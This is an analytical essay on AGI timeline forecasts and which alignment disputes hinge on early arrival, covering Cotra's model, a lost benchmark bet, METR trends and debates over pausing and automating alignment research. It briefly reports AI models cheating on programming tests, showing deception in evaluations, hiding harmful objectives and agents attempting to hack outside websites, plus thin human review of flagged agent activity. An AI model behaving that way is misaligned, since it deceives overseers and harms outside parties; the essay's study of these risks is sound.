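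Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected in 2021 that evolution and the genome may be no guide to how engineers will build AI. Daniel Kokotajlo thought much better of the model. He set each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to the value he found most plausible and got a median of about 2030. Yudkowsky responded that if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050, people must be starting from an intuition and choosing inputs to match it. Kokotajlo replied that working with the model had changed his intuition.

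Both may be describing something real. Cotra's model can't show which anchor to trust, so it can't settle a dispute between 2030 and 2050, but people who argue over it have to state which assumption they disagree about. Her colleague Tom Davidson soon found that the model left out an important possibility, that AI would speed up AI research before it became transformative. His "compute-centric" report added this and got a considerably earlier date. Open Philanthropy published the report two months after the release of ChatGPT, but an engineer who worked on it says the basic model existed by December 2021.

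### Did thirty-year medians control the money?

Yudkowsky thinks Cotra's date did serious damage. In December 2025 he wrote that Open Philanthropy and effective altruists in Oxford had held badly mistaken views on AI timelines and the chance of ruin. He believed that funding depended on these views and that their holders promoted them at the expense of saner ones. He recalled Open Philanthropy staff telling him in person that Cotra's report represented the foundation's outlook, and that MIRI should address those premises if it wanted money.

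He also said he would change his mind if he saw either of two kinds of evidence from before ChatGPT. One was that people whose median timelines were under thirty years, or who put the chance of ruin above 10%, had real power over large amounts of funding. The other was that the foundation had put its reputation behind their views. Tolerating dissent would not count, nor would publicly conceding that AGI had a 10% chance of arriving by 2036. He compared such a concession to a well-dressed expert on a sinking ship announcing, as others shout for the lifeboats, that there is a 10% chance of serious flooding within the week.

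Several people who knew the foundation answered him. In the most direct reply, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* distinguishes the scenarios staff thought most likely from the ones they funded. Many staff thought that early and dangerous scenarios were easier to influence, so they aimed most of the safety money at those. The commenter argues that the foundation's AI safety work would have looked very different if it had done whatever was best on the assumption that AI was more than thirty years away and the risk was under 10%. Another commenter credits this argument to "Buck", almost certainly Buck Shlegeris of the safety nonprofit Redwood Research.

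The second commenter says he worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley while Open Philanthropy funded it, which fits Rohin Shah, now a safety researcher at Google DeepMind. He agrees with Yudkowsky about the beliefs. He writes that if one had to attribute a view to the whole organisation around 2020, it would be a median of about thirty years and about a 10% chance of ruin. But he thinks these beliefs made little difference to grants for technical research, for the same reason Shlegeris gives.

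The longest defence comes from the person who oversaw the foundation's AI risk work from 2016 to 2022, evidently Karnofsky. He says that in November 2021, and for several years before, he put the chance of transformative AI at 50% by 2060 and at least 10% by 2036, and could sympathise with someone who said 40–50% by 2036. He now thinks it will more likely than not arrive by about 2031. He accepts that his old forecasts may have been bad, depending on how foreseeable the change was. But he writes that he spent a lot of time asking what the foundation should do if it had ten, five or three years. He adds that many people with the shortest timelines wanted more money for alignment research and less work on policy, which he thinks would have been a mistake.

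Yudkowsky also argued that when a funder says AI is probably decades off but offers money just in case, it gets papers that do more harm than good, from researchers who know what their funder believes. Shah, by contrast, recalls that someone at the foundation once refused to give him an opinion in case grantees fitted their work to it. Another commenter pointed out that outsiders' forecasts were much less accurate than the foundation's. Cotra's 2020 report expected a billion-dollar training run by 2025, while superforecasters predicted in 2022 that the largest run would cost $35 million in 2024 and only $300 million in 2050.

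Yudkowsky is mostly right about the medians. He also remembered that senior staff who disagreed with Cotra tended to give later dates, and Karnofsky's 2060 fits that. But the Oxford philosopher William MacAskill had the impression that people around the foundation generally expected AI sooner than she forecast in her report. The replies are more convincing on control of the money. In the 2016 post, a public document written years before anyone needed an excuse, the head of the programme says that a chance of AI within twenty years is a reason to spend more. But most of the other evidence is memories, many from people whose own judgement is at issue. Shlegeris himself says he isn't sure how to measure the share of funding that went to early scenarios. That would mean checking each grant to see whether it made sense only if AI came early.

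### The fire alarm and the bet

Timelines shortened quickly in 2022 among people who discuss AI safety online. In April, a LessWrong post urged the leaders of effective altruism to "pull the short-timelines fire alarm". Its author estimated a more than 30% chance that AI systems would reach extremely dangerous levels of capability in three to seven years.

Two researchers, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu, thought this was greatly overstated and worried that it would push leaders into something hasty. Barnett and Besiroglu, in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, put up to $1,000 on their disagreement. They listed seven events:

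- an AI scores above 80% on every subject in the MMLU exam;
- an AI scores above 90% on the MATH competition problems without a calculator;
- an AI solves more than 80% of a set of competition-level programming problems at the first attempt;
- an AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad;
- a company trains a single model with more than 10³⁰ FLOP, or on hardware that would cost $1 billion;
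- a robot reliably washes dishes and puts them away at close to human speed;
- Tesla's self-driving software makes fewer than one major mistake per 100,000 miles.

They offered to bet that at most one of these would happen by the start of 2026, at even odds, or by the start of 2030, at three-to-one odds in their favour.

The fire alarm post's author retracted it, called it unconstructive, and took the 2026 bet at even odds. Other readers objected to the terms. Anyone who took the 2030 version stood to win $1,000 or lose $3,000, so it made sense only for someone at least 75% sure that two of the events would happen. The original post had put the chance of a related outcome at a little over 30%, so a reader could agree with it and still refuse the bet. Barnett replied that the seven events fell well short of AGI, so anyone who gave imminent AGI a 30% chance should give them a much higher one.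 Someone else objected that the winner might be dead and unable to use the money. The usual solution is for the sceptic to pay at once and collect later if the world survives, an arrangement the economist Bryan Caplan used in a 2017 bet with Yudkowsky.

Barnett announced in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT's release, that he would probably lose the bet. He conceded in March 2023, and Besiroglu conceded that December, two years before the deadline. Barnett was later surprised that so few people had taken the other side. He wrote that the MMLU trend alone pointed to more than 90% within a few years, and that anyone who knew the benchmarks could have seen that the predictions were poor.

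The lost bet shows that two well-informed sceptics badly underestimated how fast test scores would rise. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because any two of the seven events were enough to lose, and most of them could happen without visibly affecting the economy. Barnett said at the time that he saw a huge gap between doing well on a handful of benchmarks and reshaping the economy, and he could lose the bet without giving up that view.

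Barnett did change his mind about the date, though, and explained why in *Updating my AI timelines* (Barnett, December 2022). He had expected language models to struggle with long chains of reasoning, where one mistake can ruin everything after it, but using them persuaded him otherwise. He didn't think the model behind ChatGPT had major new abilities. He had got incoherent replies from earlier versions because he was bad at writing prompts, so he had mainly learned what the models could already do. He had also built a forecasting model that gave a median of 2037, had come to think that AI would speed up AI research, and had realised that companies might soon spend $10–100 billion on training. He now expected regulation to delay AI by three to ten years, rather than the twenty he had once imagined.

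Another of his reasons was that almost everyone else was moving to earlier dates. He tried to adjust for a bandwagon effect and still thought their change in opinion justified moving his own date substantially. This may have been reasonable, but if many people did the same, part of the shift in 2022 came from people responding to one another.

Barnett's new median was 2047, which was still twenty-five years away and so counts as a long timeline by the definition used here. His distribution peaked around 2035. He defined transformative AI strictly (growth of more than 30% a year in the world economy, or something comparable), and his estimate allowed for regulation, unrelated catastrophes and a 15% chance that he was fundamentally wrong. If none of these applied, he weakly favoured a date before 2039. In a comment on the same post, a reader who put significant weight on "never" asked how many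 people with long timelines were still around.

### The evidence since ChatGPT

Impressive new systems don't automatically justify an earlier date for AGI. In a self-described unfair rant, *rohinmshah's Shortform* complains about people who expect him to shorten his timeline whenever a new advance comes out, as though he had not already expected such advances. Suppose a researcher gives AGI by 2040 a 50% chance and is 90% sure that models will stay on their current trend this year. If staying on trend would raise her estimate to 52%, then falling off it would have to lower the estimate to 32%, because 0.9 × 52 + 0.1 × 32 = 50. Her estimate should change much only if the year's results surprise her.

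Shah, in the 2025 exchange, named METR's measurements of task length and the descendants of Cotra's model as the work that most influences his view of timelines. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) estimates the length of task that a model completes half the time. This was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in March 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in August 2025. The length has doubled about every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, and every 89 days since 2024. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) puts the recent pace at roughly one doubling every four months.

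People who extend this line arrive at early dates. A working month is about 167 hours, or 47 times the figure for GPT-5, so reaching it would take between five and six more doublings. Models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027 if the figure doubles every four months, or in August 2028 at the slower pace of the whole series.

But a model that succeeds at half of such tasks still fails at the other half, and the tasks are tidier than most jobs. METR corrected its method in March 2026 and cut its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. It also says that its current tasks can't give reliable figures above sixteen hours, so the trend is least certain at the longer task lengths that the forecasts depend on.

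Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single capabilities index. Its *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score rose about 90% faster after April 2024 than before, at around 15 points a year. A later update, with data to September 2026, gives 14 points a year. The index is a useful check on METR's results because it doesn't depend on one set of software tasks, and it suggests that progress sped up once and has since held steady. Nobody knows how many points amount to AGI, so the index is a better guide to how fast AI is improving than to how far away AGI is.

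The companies' reports of AI doing AI research bear more directly on the loop that Davidson added to Cotra's model. Anthropic said in September 2026 that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Anthropic, which sells Claude, used its own models to make these ratings. In a less favourable outside test, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents unpublished research questions from two machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't establish a rate, but they suggest that agents are worse at judging what is worth concluding than at running experiments.

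Outside the laboratories, output hasn't always grown as much as activity. The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang found in 2026 that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. This is roughly what one would expect given the huge gap Barnett described between benchmark results and economic effects.

Forecasts have moved in both directions. The *AI 2027* forecasters moved their dates somewhat later during 2025 and appear to have moved them earlier again in 2026, though both changes were small compared with the width of Kokotajlo's 80% interval.

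### Whose dates moved?

A timeline can get shorter because the forecaster predicts an earlier date or because time passes. Several people whose forecasts are on record have barely changed their dates.

| Forecaster | Earlier median | Later median | Change in the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toby Ord | 2034 for AGI (stated 2017) | 2038 for transformative AI (2026) | 17 years to 12 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | About 2030 for transformative AI (early 2020s) | 2030 for AI at least equal to top experts (2026) | Under 10 years to 4 |
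| Matthew Barnett | 2047 for economic growth above 30% a year (2022) | About 2045 for growth about ten times faster (2025) | 25 years to 20 |
| Holden Karnofsky | 2060 for transformative AI (2021) | About 2031 for transformative AI (2025) | 39 years to 6 |
| Machine learning researchers, AI Impacts | 2061 for every task (2016) | 2042 for every task (2024) | 45 years to 18 |

The wait Ord expected became five years shorter, even though his date moved four years later, and the change of definition may explain part of that move. Kokotajlo's dates shifted but ended up roughly where they started. Karnofsky and the machine learning researchers brought their dates forward by decades. This looks more like people who once gave late dates moving towards a group that had always given early ones than like the whole field moving steadily towards earlier dates.

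Ord supplied the best evidence for that earlier group in the Effective Altruism Forum replies to Yudkowsky. In 2017 he and seven colleagues at the Future of Humanity Institute, a research centre in Oxford, each drew a probability curve for when AGI would arrive, without seeing the others' curves. Their medians were 2024, 2032, 2034, 2034, 2034, 2035, 2054 and 2079. The middle value, 2034, is a year later than the median at the 2026 summit. MacAskill remembers 2017 as the year of a timelines scare, when a couple of leading safety researchers argued that AGI would arrive within five years. Many others, including close advisers to people at Open Philanthropy, expected it in ten to twenty years.

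Little of this was public. One LessWrong commenter recalls a private talk given in 2018 by about two people whom Open Philanthropy treated as senior advisers on AI. They took short timelines seriously but insisted on confidentiality because they feared that others would conclude that AI was important but not that it was dangerous. If such secrecy was common, the published forecasts of the time understate how seriously the field took short timelines, and the later change was less sudden than it looks.

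The belief in a serious chance of advanced AI within twenty years therefore goes back to at least 2016, when it was Open Philanthropy's public position. By 2017, at least one Oxford group had a median within twenty years. Medians within ten years are more recent. In Ord's 2017 exercise, only one of the eight people gave a median that early, for 2024, which has now passed. At the 2026 summit, at least 43 of the 59 respondents gave a median within ten years.

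## Which disputes about alignment depend on AI arriving soon?

People who agree that AGI may well arrive within twenty years still disagree about most of what to do about it. If everyone learned today that AGI would arrive in 2070 and that nobody could build it sooner, some of these disputes would continue much as before, but in others one side would lose its best argument.

| Dispute | Role of the date | If AGI came in 2070 |
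|---|---|---|
| How hard is alignment, and how likely is loss of control? | Irrelevant to the difficulty, but affects the risk | People would have longer to work on the same problem |
| Will the last stage of progress be sudden or gradual? | Irrelevant | Almost nothing would change |
| Should AI systems take over alignment research? | Changes the weight of each side | Less reason to hurry, same objections |
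| Is misaligned AI a bigger worry than people using AI to seize power? | Changes the weight of each side | Both dangers would remain |
| Should researchers work on theory or on current models? | One argument needs an early arrival | Theory would have time to pay off |
| Should developers pause or continue with safeguards? | Pausing now needs an early arrival | Only the case for stopping later would survive |

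The test is somewhat artificial. According to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, by November 2026 Claude was writing more than 90% of the code that Anthropic merged, so progress would have to become extremely slow for AGI to take another 44 years. Anyone who learned that it would take that long would also learn something about the technology. But the test still works as long as the rest of each argument stays fixed.

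People who share a premise can still disagree about the problem. For *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), published by the research nonprofit FAR AI, McLean interviewed 17 AI safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024 and concluded that the field was more split on important questions than outsiders might infer. Seven interviewees accepted to some degree the best-known story of catastrophe, in which a misaligned AI system takes control of the world, and two explicitly rejected it. Seven expected the first human-level AI to resemble a scaled-up language model, while four expected something quite different. Three wanted to slow AI development, and three thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake.

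McLean chose the interviewees partly for the diversity of their opinions, so the group was likely to look divided. All of them took existential risk from AI at least somewhat seriously, and nobody from MIRI was available. Not every interview covered every topic, so the eight people who neither accepted nor rejected the takeover story may not have discussed it. The interviews are good evidence that people experienced in AI safety hold all of these positions, but not of how common each one is.

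### How hard is alignment?

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks the problem "increasingly looks solvable". In his essay *Alignment is not solved*, he recalls a worry that heavy use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by trial and error and rewards it for success, could turn language models into agents that pursue unwanted goals and hide that they are doing so. Among early models trained this way, Claude Sonnet 3.7 often cheated on programming tests, and OpenAI's o1 showed high rates of deception in evaluations. Some people at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security argued that developers have since substantially reduced such behaviour.

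Others at the summit held that current models are meaningfully misaligned, and that the same misalignment in more capable systems would threaten humanity's survival. But people can also think current models are well aligned and still worry about later ones. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, an essay originally written for Anthropic staff, describes most current language models as pretty well aligned.

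*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) notes that there is little scientific consensus on how difficult alignment is, and quotes Anthropic's view that the difficulty could lie anywhere from "very easy to impossible". *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that the dispute has lasted so long partly because nobody can get decisive evidence until sufficiently capable systems exist. Researchers expect most current techniques to work only over a limited range of AI abilities, and they can't yet test them beyond that range.

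None of these arguments depends on AI arriving soon. If a training method tends to produce deceptive agents, it will do so whether it is used in 2030 or 2070.

The chance of losing control of AI, by contrast, depends on how much people do to prevent it before AGI arrives. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt calls existential risk from misalignment "very elastic to how much people try". He thinks it could fall to 7% given the political will for international coordination and a large investment in safety work.

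If AI arrives later, people have longer to work on alignment, but the extra time matters only if the problem is moderately hard. Suppose a thousand researchers work on alignment each year. They will have done about 7,000 researcher-years of work by 2033 and 44,000 by 2070. They will solve a problem that takes 500 researcher-years by either date, and one that takes a million by neither. The later date changes the outcome only if the problem takes between 7,000 and 44,000 researcher-years, so timelines should matter little to someone who thinks alignment is very easy or impossible. The calculation also overstates the benefit of a later date, because much of the early work might be guesswork if decisive evidence requires capable systems.

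In the summit survey, attendees largely agreed about when AGI would arrive, but their estimates of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%, with a median of 25%. Earlier dates correlated only weakly with higher risk estimates (−0.25), so differences in dates account for roughly 6% of the variation in risk estimates. With 59 people, a simple 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.48 to just above zero, so the link itself is uncertain.

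The weak correlation doesn't prove that the date has little effect on risk, because the attendees' dates covered a fairly narrow range, which usually makes a correlation look weaker. Adding fifty people who expected AGI in 2080 might have produced a much stronger one. But the attendees clearly have some reason other than their dates for disagreeing so widely about risk.

### Will the last stage be sudden or gradual?

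One dispute is about how fast an intelligence explosion would be. Four of McLean's interviewees thought a very fast transition was likely, and one thought it unlikely. The machine learning researcher David Krueger found it highly plausible that the world could go from roughly normal to having superhuman systems "running amok" in less than a month. He argued that people are a bottleneck in research because they can make only a few decisions a day. Ajeya Cotra expected the transition to take between several months and a couple of years.

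Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) assume "approximate continuity" in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Google DeepMind's plan for avoiding severe harm from AGI. They mean that general abilities won't jump by a large amount when inputs such as computation and research effort rise fairly gradually. But they also find it plausible that automated research will make those inputs grow extremely fast, and they state that they assume no limit on how much progress could happen in a year.

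AI progress can be gradual from one step to the next and still be fast in calendar time. Suppose every tenfold increase in research effort improves AI by one step of the same size. If people need four years to increase their effort tenfold, AI advances one step every four years. If automated researchers can do it in two months, AI advances six steps a year. An engineer who tests the system at each step still sees gradual progress, but if a legislature needs two years to pass a law, AI advances twelve steps in that time.

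Neither side needs to know what year the transition begins. A 2070 date might be weak evidence about its speed, but it isn't obvious in which direction. By then there would presumably be far more computing hardware, so people could run a great many copies of the first automated researcher, which favours a sudden transition. But needing 44 more years of work would suggest that AI research is very hard, even for machines.

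The other disputes depend more on how quickly AI goes from human-level to far beyond it than on when that happens. If it takes a month, people will have very little time to react, whether that month falls in 2030 or 2070.

### Should AI systems do the alignment research?

Some of the people who most want AI to do alignment research have set an explicit deadline for it. AXRP's *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), an AI safety podcast interview, discusses the OpenAI team that Leike and Ilya Sutskever set up to solve alignment for superintelligent AI within four years. The team planned to build a trustworthy AI researcher of roughly human ability and use it to solve the rest of the problem.

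The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives the fullest case for this approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* Making superintelligence safe might take a huge amount of difficult work, and human researchers are slow and scarce. If AI speeds up the development of more powerful AI while safety work still moves at human speed, there probably won't be enough time. Carlsmith therefore wants an "alignment MVP", an AI that can safely do every part of alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that this can't be harder to build than an aligned superintelligence, because anyone who could build the superintelligence could also build the MVP. The MVP might be much easier to build, and it could then help with the work that follows.

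In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that the plan could fail even if none of the AIs doing the research is secretly working against its developers. The plan has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of how likely the next system is to be hiding a harmful objective. Producing it involves many judgements that people make badly and can't easily check, such as what a test on a safe, weak model implies about a dangerous, strong one, or how to combine pieces of evidence that may all be wrong for the same reason.

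Evidence from several tests is hard to combine because the tests may all fail for the same reason. Suppose ten tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is one in ten billion. But if all ten rely on the same assumption about how models behave, and there's a 5% chance that the assumption is false and every test fails, the chance of missing the model is at least 5%. A developer who treated the tests as independent would be far too confident in them. Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, think using AI systems as researchers will make this problem worse. Copies of one model share training and data, so they are likely to share mistakes. Training on human approval also leaves behind the mistakes that human reviewers are least likely to notice.

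A reader of Carlsmith's essay suggests in the LessWrong thread *can we safely automate alignment research* that capabilities research may be inherently easier to automate than alignment research. Developers can eventually judge capabilities research by fairly objective results, such as revenue or chip production, but they must rely on fallible human judgement to evaluate alignment research.

Experiments so far don't settle the matter. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) tested automated researchers on ten alignment failures, alongside 28 people who each had at least a year of technical safety experience and a paper on the failure they worked on. The automated researchers could reduce failures that people already understand well. But every task came with public benchmarks or automated tools for measuring success, and according to the paper, the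 results may not extend to open-ended research that people find hard to supervise. Bowkis and colleagues are worried about that kind of research, so the results give Carlsmith some support but do little to answer their concern.

If AI arrived in 2070, the argument about undetected mistakes would be unaffected. Carlsmith's case for automation would be weaker, because human researchers would have 44 more years to work on the problem first. He lists long timelines among the alternatives to automation, though he thinks it unwise to count on them. But part of his case would remain. If AI began to improve itself rapidly in 2069 and the humans hadn't finished, it would outpace them as much as it would now. Shah and colleagues also conclude that AI will eventually have to do the vast majority of the thinking in AI safety. They derive this from the assumption that AI won't stop at human ability, an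 assumption that doesn't specify a date.

Companies are already handing much of the work to AI. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, a report written to warn policymakers about this, comes from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. The report estimates that AI monitors at Anthropic flag about 100,000 records of agent activity a week as potentially harmful, and that people review about 50 of them, roughly 0.0001% or less of everything the agents do. It says that people still make the most consequential decisions, but that the companies expect to remove people from the process entirely in 2027 or 2028. It also argues that the risk doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion and could begin now. If so, learning that AGI was 44 years away would be only limited comfort, because agents well short of AGI already have access to the systems that train their successors.

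### Misaligned AI, or people with AI?

Alex Turner, one of McLean's interviewees and later a co-author of Google DeepMind's plan, doubts that AI will take over because of misunderstanding its instructions. In early arguments about AI risk, the AI was something like a genie that obeys the letter of a wish and ruins its intent. Language models, he says, usually understand a short request quite well. If an AI does take over, he expects it to be because a person asked it to. Another interviewee, Nora Belrose, gave AI takeover about a 1% chance and permanent, extreme inequality about 5%. Most people can now earn something from their labour, which limits how poor they can get, but she argues that this limit might disappear if AI does everything better.

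People who worry more about misalignment can accept all this and reply that even a would-be dictator has to control the AI before using it. A system that pursues its own goals would endanger its owner as well as everyone else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) treats AI takeover and the concentration of power as separate challenges, and asks which problems people can leave for an aligned superintelligence to solve. Problems can't wait if they arise early or if the opportunity to address them ends early. A seizure of power could well meet both conditions, since whoever controls the first powerful systems might use them before anyone else has comparable help.

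The organisers of the 2026 summit asked attendees whether the community should devote more or fewer resources to each risk, on a scale from −2 to +2. People using AI to seize power, for instance to set up a permanent authoritarian state, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more or much more work on it. Misaligned AI takeover averaged −0.14. Respondents could also pick up to three of 14 areas that most deserved significant extra resources. Only 15% picked technical safety research, which came tenth, while advocacy and policy work came near the top.

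The organisers then split the answers about misaligned AI by timeline. People whose median for AGI was 2032 or earlier leaned towards giving the problem more resources, and people with later medians leaned substantially towards giving it fewer. The later group accounts for almost all of the negative average. Both groups have short timelines, so a difference of a few years may be enough to produce this disagreement. A plausible reason is that those who expect AGI in 2031 think researchers will have to rely on current alignment methods, while those who expect it in 2037 think there is time to improve them.

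The survey didn't ask for reasons, though, so other explanations are possible. Somebody who is generally more alarmed about AI may give earlier dates and also want more money for alignment, without one causing the other. One reader pointed out that the question was ambiguous, because some respondents may have voted to expand everything while others assumed a fixed budget and had to cut something. The memos about human power grabs could also have raised the +0.78, at least among people who read them before answering.

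Misalignment and power grabs would both still be dangers if AI arrived in 2070. With decades more for alignment research, it might make sense to spend a smaller share of today's budget on misalignment, as the later group at the summit preferred. Work on power grabs would also change. Rules aimed at today's AI companies and governments might be useless by 2070, when others could be in charge, but stronger courts and legislatures would still be worth having. The date affects how to divide effort between the two dangers, but it doesn't give either side a decisive argument.

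### Theory, or work on current models?

Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for any agent to have goals, hold beliefs and make choices. Its supporters hope for results that will still hold when AI is much more capable. Many of McLean's interviewees were sceptical of theory. Nine thought the field had relied too much on abstract arguments about AI risk, and four made the same criticism of the research itself. Adrià Garriga-Alonso said that past purely theoretical projects hadn't worked well and that he expected the same of current ones.

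Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, defended MIRI's older theoretical work by saying that there were no highly capable models to experiment on at the time. He now thinks the best work is all empirical. Richard Ngo defended basic science more broadly, arguing that understanding tends to help in ways nobody can predict. Apart from Hubinger's point about what was possible at the time, these arguments are about which methods produce knowledge, so they would be equally strong if AGI were coming in 2070.

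Google DeepMind explicitly gives timing as its reason for concentrating on current models. Shah and colleagues are highly uncertain when powerful AI will arrive, but they find it plausible that developers will build it by 2030. By powerful AI they mean AI that at least matches the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. They therefore want an "anytime" approach, which a company could put in place quickly if necessary, and they favor measures that fit easily into the way companies already train models.

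They leave foundational work out of the plan because it could take many years to produce results. They still say it may offer greater safety, and they recommend investing in agent foundations, the science of deep learning and formal methods. If AGI were coming in 2070, companies would no longer have this reason to leave foundational work out of their main plans. Companies might still prefer experiments, but they would need an argument like Garriga-Alonso's.

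A later arrival date would also weaken a common argument for studying current models. Two of McLean's interviewees wanted to prepare for human-level AI built on current methods, however likely it was, because researchers can study today's systems but not unknown future ones. This argument is strong if today's methods lead to AGI in a few years, but the methods might change completely over 44 years. Another interviewee, Daniel Filan, recalled that many people once expected the first general AI to look like AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. He suspects people may be making the same mistake about language models.

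Timelines also affect the choice between kinds of experiment. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out what is happening inside a neural network, while black-box evaluation tests how a model behaves. Cotra thought evaluations could get researchers up to 85% of what they need. Interpretability might get them to 100% if there were breakthroughs, but she said "I don't think we necessarily have the time". Hubinger considered interpretability essential because he thought it was the only way to rule out deception completely. If AGI were coming in 2070, Cotra's objection about time would no longer apply, although interpretability could still fail if networks contain no structure that people can understand.

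### Pause, or continue with safeguards?

Ben Cottier, whom McLean also interviewed, wanted to buy time because he wasn't optimistic about finding good alignment strategies quickly. He expected that people would eventually find a safe way to build AGI if they had time to try enough approaches. One respondent to the summit survey wanted "much more" work on a slowdown or pause, accepting that it would be very hard to achieve but thinking that all the full-speed alternatives looked fragile.

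Belrose thinks a pause would backfire. Alignment research would suffer because researchers would have to test their ideas on weak models. Progress might be more sudden once the pause ended, and some development would move underground or to places with looser rules. Turner would prefer slower AI progress, but he thinks calls for a pause are a panicked reaction to poorly founded technical fears.

If AGI were coming in 2070, it would be very hard to justify pausing in 2026. The world would give up decades of benefits from AI that was nowhere near AGI, and Belrose's objection about weak models would be much stronger, because researchers would be studying systems 44 years behind the dangerous ones. The case for pausing frontier development now to keep AGI under human control therefore depends on there being a substantial chance that AGI will arrive soon.

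The case for being able to stop AI development later doesn't depend on AI arriving soon. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) has "premature" in its title, which is best read as "before people know how to do it safely", whatever the year. A rule that no company may build a system above some level of ability until it can show that the system is safe would be as reasonable if such systems became possible in 2070 as in 2030, and only the urgency would differ. If the date were 2070 and the agreement took ten years to negotiate, governments could begin in 2060 and still finish in time, though starting so late would be risky.

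One argument for slowing AI development doesn't depend on when AI arrives, and neither does Belrose's objection to it. *Against racing to AGI* notes that many commentators think safety research advances substantially more slowly than AI capabilities. If so, waiting isn't enough by itself, because the gap could keep growing for decades. A slowdown helps if it holds back capabilities more than safety research, but Belrose objects that it might do the reverse.

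### Do timelines hardly matter for technical work?

A safety researcher who has written several posts about timelines argues that moderate differences between them don't matter much for deciding what to do. In this researcher's view, median forecasts of six and fifteen years lead to fairly similar decisions. A large change in the chance of a very early arrival matters more. If the chance that AI will fully automate AI research within three years rose from 20% to 50%, that could justify a substantial change of strategy. Otherwise, the researcher would rather argue about how fast the last stage will be.

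This argument is quite persuasive for the kind of work in Google DeepMind's plan. Suppose one researcher's median is 2032 and another's is 2041, but both think there is at least a 10% chance of powerful AI by 2030. Both have good reason to want safety measures that a company can put in place quickly, so they could work on the same project despite disagreeing about the median.

But both of them accept that AGI could come soon. The six-year and fifteen-year medians in the original example are both short timelines, and a reader of the post replied that the difference between a ten-year median and a hundred-year one matters a lot. If AGI were certain to arrive in 2070, rather than having a 10% chance of arriving by 2030, the case for "anytime" measures against it would fail. So the claim that timelines hardly matter depends on the short-timelines premise, though only in its weaker form, that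 an early arrival is likely enough to plan around. People who accept this premise may stop discussing timelines and reasonably feel that their work doesn't depend on them, even though it depends on the premise they share.

The claim is weaker outside technical work. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who worked at OpenAI, wrote that the right actions were mostly insensitive to timelines. A reply from around the end of 2022 argued that governance plans should look very different if AGI would arrive before 2030 rather than after. For AGI before 2030, it favoured working with the few companies that could plausibly build it and recruiting senior researchers who could contribute at once. For AGI after 2030, it favoured training newcomers, building a safety community in China and working with national governments. It gave a 70% chance that national policy would have no strong positive effect if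 AGI came before 2030. A commenter disagreed, expecting governments to be central to any development of advanced AI, even if it happened early.

Some technical work doesn't depend on the premise even in its weaker form. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* notes that misaligned agents have already tried to hack government websites and outside companies. Someone who was certain that AGI wouldn't arrive until 2070 would still want companies to monitor the agents they use now, though they might go about it differently. Shah and colleagues recommend handling most risks by releasing a technology in stages and fixing problems as they appear, except where the harm would be too severe to wait and see. A person who expected AGI in 2070 could rely on this trial and error for much longer, unless they thought that systems well short of AGI could also do severe harm.

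## Why plan for an early arrival when the date is uncertain?

According to the leverage argument, a safety researcher can plan for AI arriving early without expecting it to, if she thinks her work would have enough extra influence in that case to make up for the lower probability of an early arrival.

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research makes a brief case for planning around an early arrival in his reply to *Broad Timelines*, an essay Toby Ord posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on 19 March 2026. If AI arrives soon, few people will have had time to join the field, so each person already in it matters more. The world will also look much as it does today, so people can aim their work at known companies and training methods. Greenblatt adds that people may think more clearly about concrete, near-term problems. He also expects an early arrival to be more dangerous and thinks most safety work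 achieves more where the danger is greater.

Higher risk from an early arrival increases the leverage of safety work only up to a limit. Suppose a given effort changes the odds of catastrophe by a fixed small proportion. The probability of catastrophe, p, then changes by an amount proportional to p × (1 − p), which is 0.16 when p is 20%, 0.25 when it is 50%, and 0.09 when it is 90%. Someone who thinks an early arrival raises the risk from 20% to 50% would have about 1.6 times as much leverage if AI arrives early as if it arrives later. Someone who thinks it raises the risk from 50% to 90% would have only about a third as much, and so has a reason to plan for later dates, when success is more likely. The 2026 summit attendees differed so widely on the risk that they could disagree about leverage even if they all expected AI in the same year.

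### Probability times leverage

The argument is easier to check as a sum:

value of the work = Σ over arrival dates of (probability of that date × leverage at that date × share of the work that has matured by then).

A monitoring tool that is ready this month will be available in time for almost any date on which advanced AI might arrive, whereas a six-year training programme provides its full benefit only if advanced AI arrives after the programme ends, and none if it arrives sooner.

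A planner who gives early arrival a 25% chance can do work that is useful only if AI arrives early or work that is useful only if it arrives later, and she could finish either in time. If both have the same leverage, the work for a late arrival is worth three times as much, because late arrival is three times as likely. The early work therefore needs three times the leverage to be worth as much.

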